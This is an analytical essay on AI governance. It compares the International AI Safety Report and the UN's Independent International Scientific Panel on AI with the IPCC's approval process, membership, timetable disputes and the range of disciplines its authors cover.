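# Could an IPCC-style assessment body work for advanced AI, and could it turn health, labour and development expertise into governance?

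## What an assessment body is, and which ones now cover AI

An assessment body is a standing group of experts that reviews existing research on a subject for governments. It does no new research and makes no rules. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 2018, governments and researchers have several times proposed a similar body for AI, and two efforts now come close. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a series that governments launched at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, deals with the risks of the most capable AI systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) covers a much wider range of subjects. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 experts in February 2026, and it published its first report on 1 July 2026.

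### What such a body does

Research institutes, assessment bodies, standards bodies and regulators would each respond differently to the question of whether chatbots help amateurs break into computer systems. A research institute would recruit amateurs, give half of them a chatbot and compare the number of break-ins in each group. An assessment body would review that study alongside all the others on the question, then tell governments what the studies show together, how certain the findings are and where experts disagree. A standards body would set out how developers should test a model for this problem before release. A regulator could order the test and fine a company that skipped it.

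*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes similar distinctions among eight functions that international institutions for AI might perform. One is building consensus on opportunities and risks, with the IPCC as a precedent. The paper separates this from safety research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and from setting standards, modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization.

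Assessment overlaps slightly with standard-setting and new research. The IPCC also publishes methodology reports that guide countries in counting their greenhouse gas emissions, which is close to writing a standard. The 2026 Safety Report draws on new forecasting research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Still, neither the IPCC nor the Safety Report can oblige anyone to do anything. The UN Panel likewise "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

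That last phrase reflects a rule the UN Panel shares with the IPCC, that an assessment should be policy-relevant but not prescriptive. For example, an IPCC chapter can describe how much warming a given path of emissions would bring, but it should not recommend that a government take that path.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site, recounts that scientists had by then met twice in Villach, Austria, to discuss signs that human activity was warming the climate. The panel itself consists of government representatives from 195 member countries, who make the major decisions in plenary. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the reports, in three working groups that cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation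 to it, and ways to limit it. According to the IPCC (2024), they assess published literature, put their drafts through several rounds of review, and use defined language to state how certain each finding is. A full assessment cycle usually takes five to seven years, and governments approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

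### Three tests

Governments ignore many competent assessments. Cash, Clark and colleagues examined why in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), and published the best-known version of their argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information has to be salient, credible and legitimate before it is likely to influence decisions.

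Credibility, the test scientists think of first, is whether the science is sound. Few ministers can check that, so they judge by proxies, such as who took part, what the procedure was and whether the organisation has been right before. Salience is whether the information answers a question the decision-maker has, when she has it. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. Legitimacy is whether the process looked fair and whether the people affected by the result saw their concerns taken seriously.

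All three depend partly on the audience, so the same report can succeed in one country and fail in another. Doing well on two does not make up for failing on the third. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which its intended readers, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, largely ignored because its authors had pursued questions that held little interest for them. The IPCC put most of its early effort into credibility, through peer review and careful vetting, and participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists were involved.

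Fixing one weakness in an assessment body can worsen another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but the scientists look less independent. Excluding officials has the opposite effect. The IPCC's line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the text, which helps its legitimacy, but Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. That accusation damages the IPCC's credibility whether or not it is correct, because credibility depends on how others see the body.

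Cash and colleagues argued that thresholds exist but did not say where they lie. They also found that a step taken to meet one test can sometimes help with another. The framework works best as a checklist, and the following sections use it to check each working part of an assessment body for AI.

### From a Canada–France plan to two bodies

The idea of an IPCC for AI dates from 2018. On 7 June that year, the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. A mandate followed in December at a G7 conference on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The panel's backers presented it as an IPCC of AI, and it drew immediate criticism. Chivot, in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, predicted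 that it would only make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI.

The panel resembled the IPCC less closely than the slogan suggested. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, it would produce reports and assessments at its members' request, as the IPCC does. But it would also "guide AI policy development" and support AI adoption that was "human-centric" and grounded in human rights. This goes beyond describing the consequences of a choice and leaving the choice to governments.

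Then the United States refused to join. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that it was the only G7 country holding out, and that the White House considered the body unnecessary bureaucracy that might slow AI development through excessive caution. The United States reversed its position in 2020, apparently because staying out would have left China with too much influence, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*. By then the project had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) attributes the new name to American membership, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But WIRED was already using the new name before the United States joined, so the renaming may have been a concession to persuade it to join.

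Brookings blames the partnership's design for its failure to become an IPCC-style body. Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, so the other members felt that the founders owned it. Funding was mostly voluntary or in-kind, and staff turned over quickly.

Confusion over the partnership's purpose probably mattered most. The experts believed they had joined to recommend policy. Several governments, including the American one, insisted that making policy was their job and that the partnership should supply practical tools for carrying it out. Neither side was asking for a regular review of the evidence on behalf of all governments, which the IPCC exists to provide. The partnership still grew from 15 founding members to 29, and in July 2024 the OECD announced that the partnership would merge with the OECD's work on AI policy. The Brookings commentary openly favours that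 merger, so it may slightly overstate the partnership's failings.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived the original idea. In 2023 Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, proposed an intergovernmental "Commission on Frontier AI" to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. They expected difficulties because there was not yet much research to assess and states would try to politicise the work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, was a co-author and went on to lead both of the bodies that now exist.

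He got the first of those jobs within months. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned him to chair a report on the state of the science, with the backing of 28 countries and the European Union. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026.

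Pouget and colleagues thought the interim report was the most significant step so far towards a shared understanding of the risks, but they also listed its limits. Britain had written the procedures on its own, and few countries took part, most of them rich. The report covered only risks, although many governments care at least as much about the benefits, and Ireland's representative formally dissented, calling its tone "excessively negative". In terms of the three tests, working with a small group made the report quicker to produce and more scientifically credible, but less legitimate.

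The UN took longer to set up its own assessment body. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened a temporary advisory body on AI, which recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue in its final report the following year. In September 2024 member states committed themselves to both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They settled the details on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel must produce one summary report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts two days at most.

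Consensus broke down over the appointments. When the Assembly voted on the 40 nominees in February 2026, the United States objected to how the UN had chosen them and said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Inquirer reported. It was the second time in eight years that the country had objected to a body of this kind.

The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The UN had announced an inaugural annual report for July, but after three months of work the UN Panel instead produced the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) (the preliminary report), in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in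 May 2027, according to the preliminary report's web page. The UN calls the UN Panel a standing mechanism, but the resolution allows the General Assembly to decide on its continuation when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

### The two bodies compared

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | The British government, following the 2023 Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly, through resolution 79/325 |
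| Who writes it | A team of over 30 under Yoshua Bengio as chair | The 40 members, with drafting support from the UN University |
| Scope | General-purpose AI; since 2026, only risks that arise at the frontier of its capabilities | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI of all kinds, outside the military domain |
| Frequency | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | One report a year, plus short thematic briefs when the members see a need |
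| Who may change the text | The chair and writing team; national nominees give feedback | The members alone; the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings |

General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models, unlike systems built for one job, such as reading mammograms. The UN Panel may cover both, though its preliminary report is mostly about general-purpose AI.

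As the last row of the table shows, both bodies give governments a smaller role than the IPCC does. Governments make up the IPCC's panel and approve its summary, but in these two bodies they only nominate people, comment or listen, and the experts decide what the report says. Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to write its report together with member states, slowly and over a broad range of subjects, while a separate group of scientists produced a quick annual study of advanced AI. The UN adopted the broad range and the separate study exists, but the joint writing did not happen, so both reports are by independent experts and lack government approval.

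The two groups try to avoid duplicating each other's work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts from the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, partly to complement the UN Panel. The two still overlap considerably, including on labour markets and the loss of human control over AI systems. The UN Panel's members also cite the Safety Report and describe the same "evidence dilemma", in which governments can either act on AI before the evidence is available or wait for it and risk acting too late.

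The General Assembly confined both the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain, so the Panel's preliminary report leaves out military applications of AI and lethal autonomous weapons. The Panel's members took the limit to exclude chemical and biological misuse too, wherever it touches the military domain. They can ask whether AI helps a private group make a pathogen, and they list that among the questions on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Whether it helps an army do the same is outside their mandate, although much of the science is identical. The Safety Report has a different mandate, and its account of AI in real-world cyberattacks includes groups associated with states.

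## How much control governments should have

The IPCC's member governments take part in almost every stage of a report, from the outline to the wording of the summary, so anyone who wants an IPCC for AI has to decide how much of that involvement to copy. Proposals range from a panel without diplomats to a council of 40 states that could rewrite the experts' text.

### How governments shape an IPCC report

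An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where scientists and some of the report's future users draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the IPCC's elected officers) nominate the participants, and the Bureau chooses among them. Under the rules of the IPCC (2018), last amended in 2013, governments then decide in plenary whether to prepare the report and settle its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

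Political disputes over an IPCC report begin with its outline. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) draws on interviews with participants and Hughes's own observation of IPCC sessions. It describes how, before the fifth assessment of 2013–14, the larger emitters resisted any chapter heading that would prompt authors to re-examine the division of the world into developed and developing countries.

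Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. The Bureau of the relevant working group selects them and may add scientists whom nobody nominated. Governments therefore cannot appoint authors, although they do elect the Bureau. A chapter team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

IPCC authors write a first draft, which outside experts normally have eight weeks to review. The second draft goes to both experts and governments for at least eight weeks, along with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. Governments then comment in writing on the final draft of the summary. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments on its sixth assessment, fewer than 14,000 of them from the last round, which is for governments only. The authors had to give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts.

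The IPCC's timetable for its special report on cities shows roughly how long this takes. The authors first met in March 2025. Experts reviewed the first draft from October to December 2025, and experts and governments reviewed the second from May to July 2026. The final government review starts on 11 December 2026, and the approval session should follow in March 2027. The one report therefore takes two years, including 24 weeks of review. A full assessment has three such volumes and a synthesis.

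The approval session lasts about five days. According to Hughes, the delegations sit in alphabetical order and view the draft summary, about 30 pages long, on a screen, with the passage under discussion highlighted in yellow. Its authors sit on the podium and explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the new wording still matches the underlying chapters. If the argument goes on too long, the chair sends it to a smaller "contact group" or an informal huddle in a corridor, where delegates and authors work out a compromise to bring back. The session works by consensus, but a government that cannot accept a sentence may ask for a footnote recording its view.

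Governments only "accept" the full report. The IPCC (2024) defines this as agreeing that the report gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without discussing it line by line. The authors remain responsible for the chapters.

All 195 members may take part, but far fewer do. On average, 111 governments have attended the session that closes an assessment. Of the 177 countries that have attended at least one, 104 sent a single delegate, who cannot attend two contact groups at once. During the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions by the 30 or so most active governments.

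The writing is even more concentrated, with the United States, Germany and Britain supplying 34% of the people who drafted the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments. Hughes concludes that approval is where developing countries can contest a text written mostly by scientists from richer countries. This complicates the common view that scientists provide knowledge and governments interfere with it. Saint Kitts and Nevis, for example, has little chance of shaping the chapters through its own scientists, but it sent a delegation to the approval session in the sixth assessment.

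### The figures that governments removed in 2014

In April 2014, governments met to approve the fifth assessment's summary on mitigation, or limiting climate change. The draft grouped countries by income and showed each group's emissions.

Grouping countries' emissions by income was awkward because of the climate treaties. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a fixed list of developed countries, known as Annex I, had to cut their emissions first. By 2014 governments were negotiating a successor, which became the Paris Agreement, and whether to keep the old division was perhaps the most contentious question in the talks. Grouping by income departs from that division by separating fast-growing economies from the poorest developing countries and showing their emissions separately.

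The split was already visible in the written comments on the draft. One commenter, whose view Hughes matches to the position of developed countries, complained that the summary "largely neglects" the shift of emissions towards the developing world. A commenter on the other side asked the authors to delete a phrase saying that emissions outside Annex I had grown rapidly. China objected that the draft focused on the years from 2000 to 2010, which make recent growth look large, and left out how much each country had emitted per person over its history.

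A contact group worked on the problem for three days without solving it. With time running out, the delegates removed four figures, all the accompanying paragraphs and the references to the corresponding parts of the full report. The countries that opposed the income categories said they did so because policymakers "would draw on the SPM for the UNFCCC negotiations", that is, use the summary in the climate talks. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the delegates removed the material because it was too salient.

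The deletion was partly defensible. No grouping of countries is neutral, and China's complaint about the choice of years would be fair for any chart of emissions. A summary that must not prescribe policy could reasonably have shown the data by income, by treaty group and per person. Instead of adding the missing views, the delegates took everything out, because that was the only version nobody objected to.

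The analysis survived in the full report, which governments do not edit line by line. Several authors also published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, with an account of the deletion. Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* quotes a *Science* editorial that reported fears the deletion had gone too far. Another author, Robert Stavins, posted a deleted passage about international cooperation on his blog. Hughes considers these protests largely symbolic. Negotiators work from the summary, and very few will look for a missing chart in a volume of more than 1,000 pages.

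### What approval buys and what it costs

The main argument for approval is that a government which has agreed to every sentence will find it hard to disown the result. Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC authors for *A Model at its Limits* and came to a similar view. They write that the media treat each assessment as a body of findings, but that its greater achievement is arguably that all the participating governments agree on the state of knowledge. The sample was small and most of those interviewed were senior scientists based in Europe, but they had long experience of the process, and four had worked on all six assessments.

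Approval makes it awkward, but not impossible, for a government to distance itself from a report. In 2018 the IPCC's member governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. A few weeks later, at the UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report.

Government approval takes time and also makes the summaries longer. Governments ask for added qualifications and for the inclusion of findings they favour from the chapters. In the fourth and fifth assessments, the summaries grew by between 17% and 53% during approval. The sixth assessment's summary on mitigation grew from 31 pages to 53. Hughes suspects that some governments wanted it to be too long to circulate widely.

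The other common criticism is that government approval makes the IPCC too cautious, and there is a good deal of evidence that some governments push it in that direction. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, and one option was to drop "very". During approval of the sixth assessment's mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia asked seven times for the word "unabated" in sentences on cutting emissions, which would leave room for fossil fuels with carbon capture. In 2023 Finland wanted the synthesis report to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

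Under a consensus rule, strengthening a sentence takes everyone's agreement and a single delegation can hold up a strong one, so the text will probably lean towards caution even if most governments want it plain. However, the authors can refuse a change that does not match the chapters, and the summary published in 2007 did keep its "very likely". A delegation may also back down to avoid being isolated. In Madrid in 1995, at the session that approved the "discernible human influence" finding, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection to the disputed sentence after it faced the prospect of being the only country named in a footnote of dissent.

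All of this is evidence about wording. Testing whether IPCC projections have been too mild, as the critics cited by Pouget and colleagues believe, would require comparing them with what the climate later did. The record of objections does show that the summary is a poor place to look for the authors' most alarming views. This could matter more for AI than for climate, because the worst outcomes under discussion are also the most disputed, and disputed sentences are the easiest to delete.

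### A timetable nobody can agree on

The IPCC's seventh assessment began in July 2023, but governments have still not agreed when its three main volumes should appear. In the first six cycles, they took between seven months and just under two years to agree on this, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff.

Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years, and the second of these "global stocktakes" ends in November 2028. Small island states, European governments and many others want the IPCC to publish all three volumes of its assessment by then. A group that includes China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia wants a longer schedule, under which one or two volumes would come too late for the stocktake.

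The case for going slower rests on fairness. Poorer countries have fewer people to review long drafts, and their researchers take longer to get work into journals, so an early cut-off date for literature would exclude more of their work. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's contact point for the IPCC, has said that the faster schedule leaves developing countries too little time to do research and publish it. Supporters of the faster schedule reply that it is comparable to that of the fifth assessment, and that this cycle has fewer special reports than the sixth. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she also found some of the points about inclusion legitimate. Obstruction of this kind is hard to deal with because a delegation that wants delay for its own reasons can use an argument that others make in good faith.

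At the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, IPCC delegates narrowed seven timetable options to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that two of these would finish all three volumes by October 2028, while the other two would run to February or July 2029. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting without a decision. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that when the meeting resumed online in the first days of December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again. Skea had said earlier in the year that the delay was not yet affecting the science because the competing schedules did not diverge until 2027, but that date is now close.

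Long approval meetings can also shut out smaller and poorer countries, which the process is supposed to include. When the session in Hangzhou, China, ran a day over in February 2025, many delegations from small island states and the least developed countries had to leave, and the rest took the final decisions without them. It was also the first IPCC session the United States had missed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC, and by May Carbon Brief was fact-checking his claims about the panel and one of its emissions scenarios.

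The American case weakens the main argument for government approval. For more than 30 years the United States had as much control over the text as any government could have under a consensus rule, and it supplied more of the summaries' authors than any other country. Neither kept it committed to the institution once a president decided he did not want the findings.

### Four answers for AI

The simplest design leaves governments out. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. According to *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), computer scientists and researchers would lead it "rather than political appointees or diplomats". It would report regularly on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and where they might be in three years. Suleyman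 and Schmidt argued that the panel would avoid the conflicts of interest of a more active role because it would do no research of its own and propose no policies.

They presented this as the IPCC's model, but they had kept its scientists and dropped its governments. Hadrien Pouget, a lead author on the 2024 Carnegie study, responded to such designs in *The science of AI is too important to be left to the scientists*, arguing that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". A minister who had no part in a report can ignore it without consequence. Removing diplomats would also leave other interests in place, because the panel would depend on AI companies for much of its information, and companies have at least as much at stake in its findings as governments do.

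The record since then is the best defence of Suleyman and Schmidt's position. The Safety Report is close to what they described, and it appeared as an interim version and two full editions in the 27 months after the Bletchley summit. The IPCC has still not agreed on a timetable after 41 months. If the choice is between a timely report that some governments ignore and an approved one that does not appear, the timely one is clearly better for anyone who has to make a decision this year.

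Pouget and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by proposing two reports, a slow UN one produced with governments and a fast independent one. Their proposal rested on the view that reaching consensus is valuable in itself, because the officials involved go on to shape national policy and other negotiations. The fast report would need a permanent host. They considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, and found drawbacks in each.

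A government that dislikes one of two reports can quote the other. To address this, the proposal had the two bodies share advisers and staff, but not so closely that the slow one would delay the fast one. A more serious problem is that the slow body may not work at all. Pouget and colleagues admitted in 2024 that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, since later bodies had not matched its success and the IPCC itself was becoming more politicised. They suggested the biodiversity panel, IPBES, as a more flexible model. Its member governments also help set the scope and approve the summary, but usually in less detail than the IPCC's do. The IPCC's deadlock since then has made their doubts look well founded.

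*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from a group at Oxford, proposes a way to keep governments in the process while removing the single-country veto. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, would write an annual report. The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any council member could add a footnote of dissent, much as states attach reservations to treaties. The council would also approve the finished report, by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not.

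With all 40 states voting, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could protect the experts' text. That is a large improvement on the IPCC, where a single delegation can hold out until the others give in. The figures deleted in 2014 would probably have survived, since there was no sign of a two-thirds majority for removing them. But 14 states could also block approval of the whole report. And the UN's bloc of developing countries has 134 of the 193 members, slightly more than two-thirds, so if the council had the same make-up as the Assembly, a united bloc could rewrite any sentence.

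A less obvious drawback of voting is that a state that loses a vote, or adds a footnote, has put on record that it does not accept the finding, whereas a consensus text commits everyone who was in the room. A possible reply is that a footnote at least limits the damage to one paragraph, and that the planned annual cycle leaves no time for consensus on everything. In 1995 the threat of a footnote recording a lone dissent was enough to end an objection. That threat would be weaker under this design, because footnotes would be routine.

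The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any IPCC-style body for AI. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* cites critics who say that IPCC reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform and that governments fill author teams with people who share their views. CEI also warns that an AI panel might end up approving advanced models before their release.

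Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The charge of pessimism is hard to square with the record of approval sessions, where the best-documented pressure is towards weaker statements. The charge about author teams is partly right, since governments nominate many of the candidates and elect the officers who choose among them. But the known imbalance is between rich and poor countries, and under the rules teams should reflect a range of scientific views. The warning about approving models conflates the assessment with a separate agreement at Bletchley, in which leading companies agreed to test models under government supervision. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel has any power over a product.

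CEI's strongest point is that bodies tend to expand. The mandate of the 2018 Canada–France panel included an instruction to "guide AI policy development", which shows how easily an assessment body can be given a policy role too. One answer is to limit the mandate in writing. Without an assessment, governments would still need some account of what AI can do, and the most detailed ones would come from the companies selling it.

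### What the UN chose

The UN gave governments less control than most of these proposals would have. A draft resolution of March 2025 provided for two bodies, one of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and one of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Negotiators merged these into the single panel of 40 experts that resolution 79/325 set up in August.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for the 134 developing countries, says his side wanted governments to have a light link to the panel to guide its administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating the experts. By his account, richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". He was a party to the dispute, so others may remember it differently, but the split between richer and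 developing countries fits what Hughes found at the IPCC. Countries with few AI researchers have more to gain from a say over the text, because they can expect the report to draw mostly on work by scientists from countries with many.

The two sides did agree that the panel should be independent of technology companies and of the UN. UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donor money, and governments did not want any of them steering the findings, so they limited the UN's role to administrative support.

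Governments could not agree on much else about how the UN Panel should run, and adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of all member states that sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, preparing and approving reports, and making decisions. The UN Panel has no plenary, and the resolution does not set out how it should make such rules. This saved a great deal of time. The IPCC needed 16 months to agree the timetable of its second assessment, while the UN Panel published a report within four months of its first meeting. But no government has agreed to the panel's procedure, so one that dislikes a finding can attack the way the panel reached it.

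Pouget and colleagues had warned against roughly this arrangement. They wrote that a scientist-led process under the UN could dilute the material on AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every member state. The concern about legitimacy currently looks stronger than the one about dilution, because no government has to stand by the preliminary report.

Other recent panels show that the UN system has not settled on one answer. When governments created a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in June 2025, weeks before the AI resolution, they gave it a plenary of states like those of the IPCC and IPBES. On antimicrobial resistance, the General Assembly in 2024 asked four international organisations, including the World Health Organization, to set up an independent panel on the evidence. AI is therefore unusual among new subjects, partly because the technology moves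 quickly and partly because it had no established circle of officials to fill a plenary. Chemicals had such a circle because its regulators have worked together under treaties for decades.

In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, as Desmarais reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and the European allies of the United States all voted in favour. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

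The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN had gone well beyond its remit in creating the panel, and that it was not for the UN "to dictate" how countries govern AI. This is wrong about the panel, which cannot dictate anything, but as a worry about what the UN might do next it is close to CEI's argument. No rule about who edits a report would fully answer that worry. An IPCC-style plenary would have let the United States block sentences it disliked, and some of the panel's supporters may come to regret not offering that power. But the United States had the same power at the IPCC, and had already decided to give it up by the time of the vote.

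## Who sits on the panel and who pays for it

The UN Panel's findings do not need government approval, so their authority depends largely on who sits on the panel, who helps its members and who funds the work.

### How the UN chose 40 people from 2,600

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to advertise for candidates and recommend 40 for the Assembly to appoint. Under the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants had until 31 October 2025 to submit a form and a CV in English. The position is unpaid. The United Nations says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one in 65 got a seat. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

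The UN General Assembly asked for "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields", an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

The call for candidates listed the "related fields" that counted. It named health, as an area where people apply AI, but not labour or development. The list did include AI's effects on society and the economy, so a labour economist who studies automation could have applied. An authority on minimum wages or hospital purchasing who had never worked on AI would have struggled to qualify. UN News (2026) reported that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told journalists the UN had picked people for their globally recognised expertise in AI.

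The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Princeton and ETH Zurich also have two each, the most the rules allow.

The limit on nationality applies to members' citizenship, not to where they work. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that over half the members are based in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States. Only two members are American. Eight members come from African countries, but only three are based in one. Kherroubi Garcia does not think members working abroad is bad in itself, since people who have moved know more than one place.

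### Disciplines

Based on the short biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page, 32 of the 40 members can be classed under computing, which here includes AI, data science and engineering. This count puts everyone under computing unless the biography names another field as the person's profession, professorship or earlier career. The other eight are two physicists, a philosopher, a journalist, a physician, an economist, a specialist in AI governance and a researcher on children's rights online.

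Kherroubi Garcia's count also puts eight members outside computer science and engineering, one of them in medicine, but his list has an environmental scientist and no economist. Counting both of those fields would make nine.

The physician is Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of PATH, a global health non-profit. He has led digital health and AI research and projects worth more than $250 million, and is the only member whose biography comes close to public health. At least two computer scientists, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind and Lior Rokach at Ben-Gurion University, also work on health. The UN had announced health as one of the subjects for the panel's "deep dives".

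No member's biography mentions labour economics, industrial relations, or a career in a trade union or employers' organisation. The panel's economist, Leslie Teo, was chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and now leads a project to build a language model for Southeast Asia. Development is somewhat better represented. No member lists development economics as a field, but at least four do related work: Mateen, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria, and Anna Korhonen, whose research at Cambridge includes AI for sustainable development.

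Short biographies leave things out, so a zero here means only that no member presents the subject as a main qualification. A panel can also draw on research outside its members' fields. The preliminary report cites a randomised trial of AI in breast screening and several papers by economists on technology and productivity. Any competent scientist can find such studies, but an outsider is less likely to know which results specialists have stopped trusting, or which well-known paper used an odd sample. A panel with one physician and no labour economist has few members who could tell the others.

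The IPCC draws on a wider range of disciplines than the UN Panel, mainly because it has many more authors. A crop scientist or an expert on flood insurance can help write about the impacts of climate change without knowing how to build a climate model. The UN Panel has 40 members to cover every subject, and all of them are expected to have expertise in AI or a closely related field. A climate panel chosen the same way would consist mostly of climatologists, who would have to assess the research on farming and disease themselves.

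Adding a discipline to an assessment can start new arguments. For its second assessment, in 1995, the IPCC assigned the economic and social side of climate change to its third working group, where economists put a monetary value on the deaths that warming would cause. They based the value on what people would pay to avoid a risk, so a death in a poor country counted for far less than one in a rich country. Developing countries objected strongly, the economists declined to rewrite the chapter, and governments approved a summary that did not endorse the figures. The method was ordinary in economics, and it took people from outside the discipline to challenge it. A single labour economist on the UN Panel would be a clear improvement, but she would bring one school's habits and have no colleague there to challenge them.

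The panel can partly make up for its gaps without new members, because the resolution allows it to form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It had little time to do so before it published its preliminary report in July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts.

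### Who helped with the drafting

Three people from the UN University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the panel's members on content and to the university only on administration, which was meant to protect the panel's independence.

The preliminary report also lists nine rapporteurs, all UN officials. Three came from UNESCO, two each from the ITU and the UN human rights office, and one each from the UN Industrial Development Organization and the Department of Peace Operations. None came from the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Labour Organization (ILO) or the UN Development Programme (UNDP).

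This is weaker evidence than it looks. The list does not describe what the rapporteurs did, and in many UN meetings a rapporteur mostly takes notes and summarises the discussion. The Industrial Development Organization works mainly with developing countries, so someone who knew about development probably took part. The General Assembly had asked for support "within existing resources", so agencies had to lend staff they were already paying. The project excludes military AI but still included a peacekeeping official, which suggests that availability mattered more than subject knowledge.

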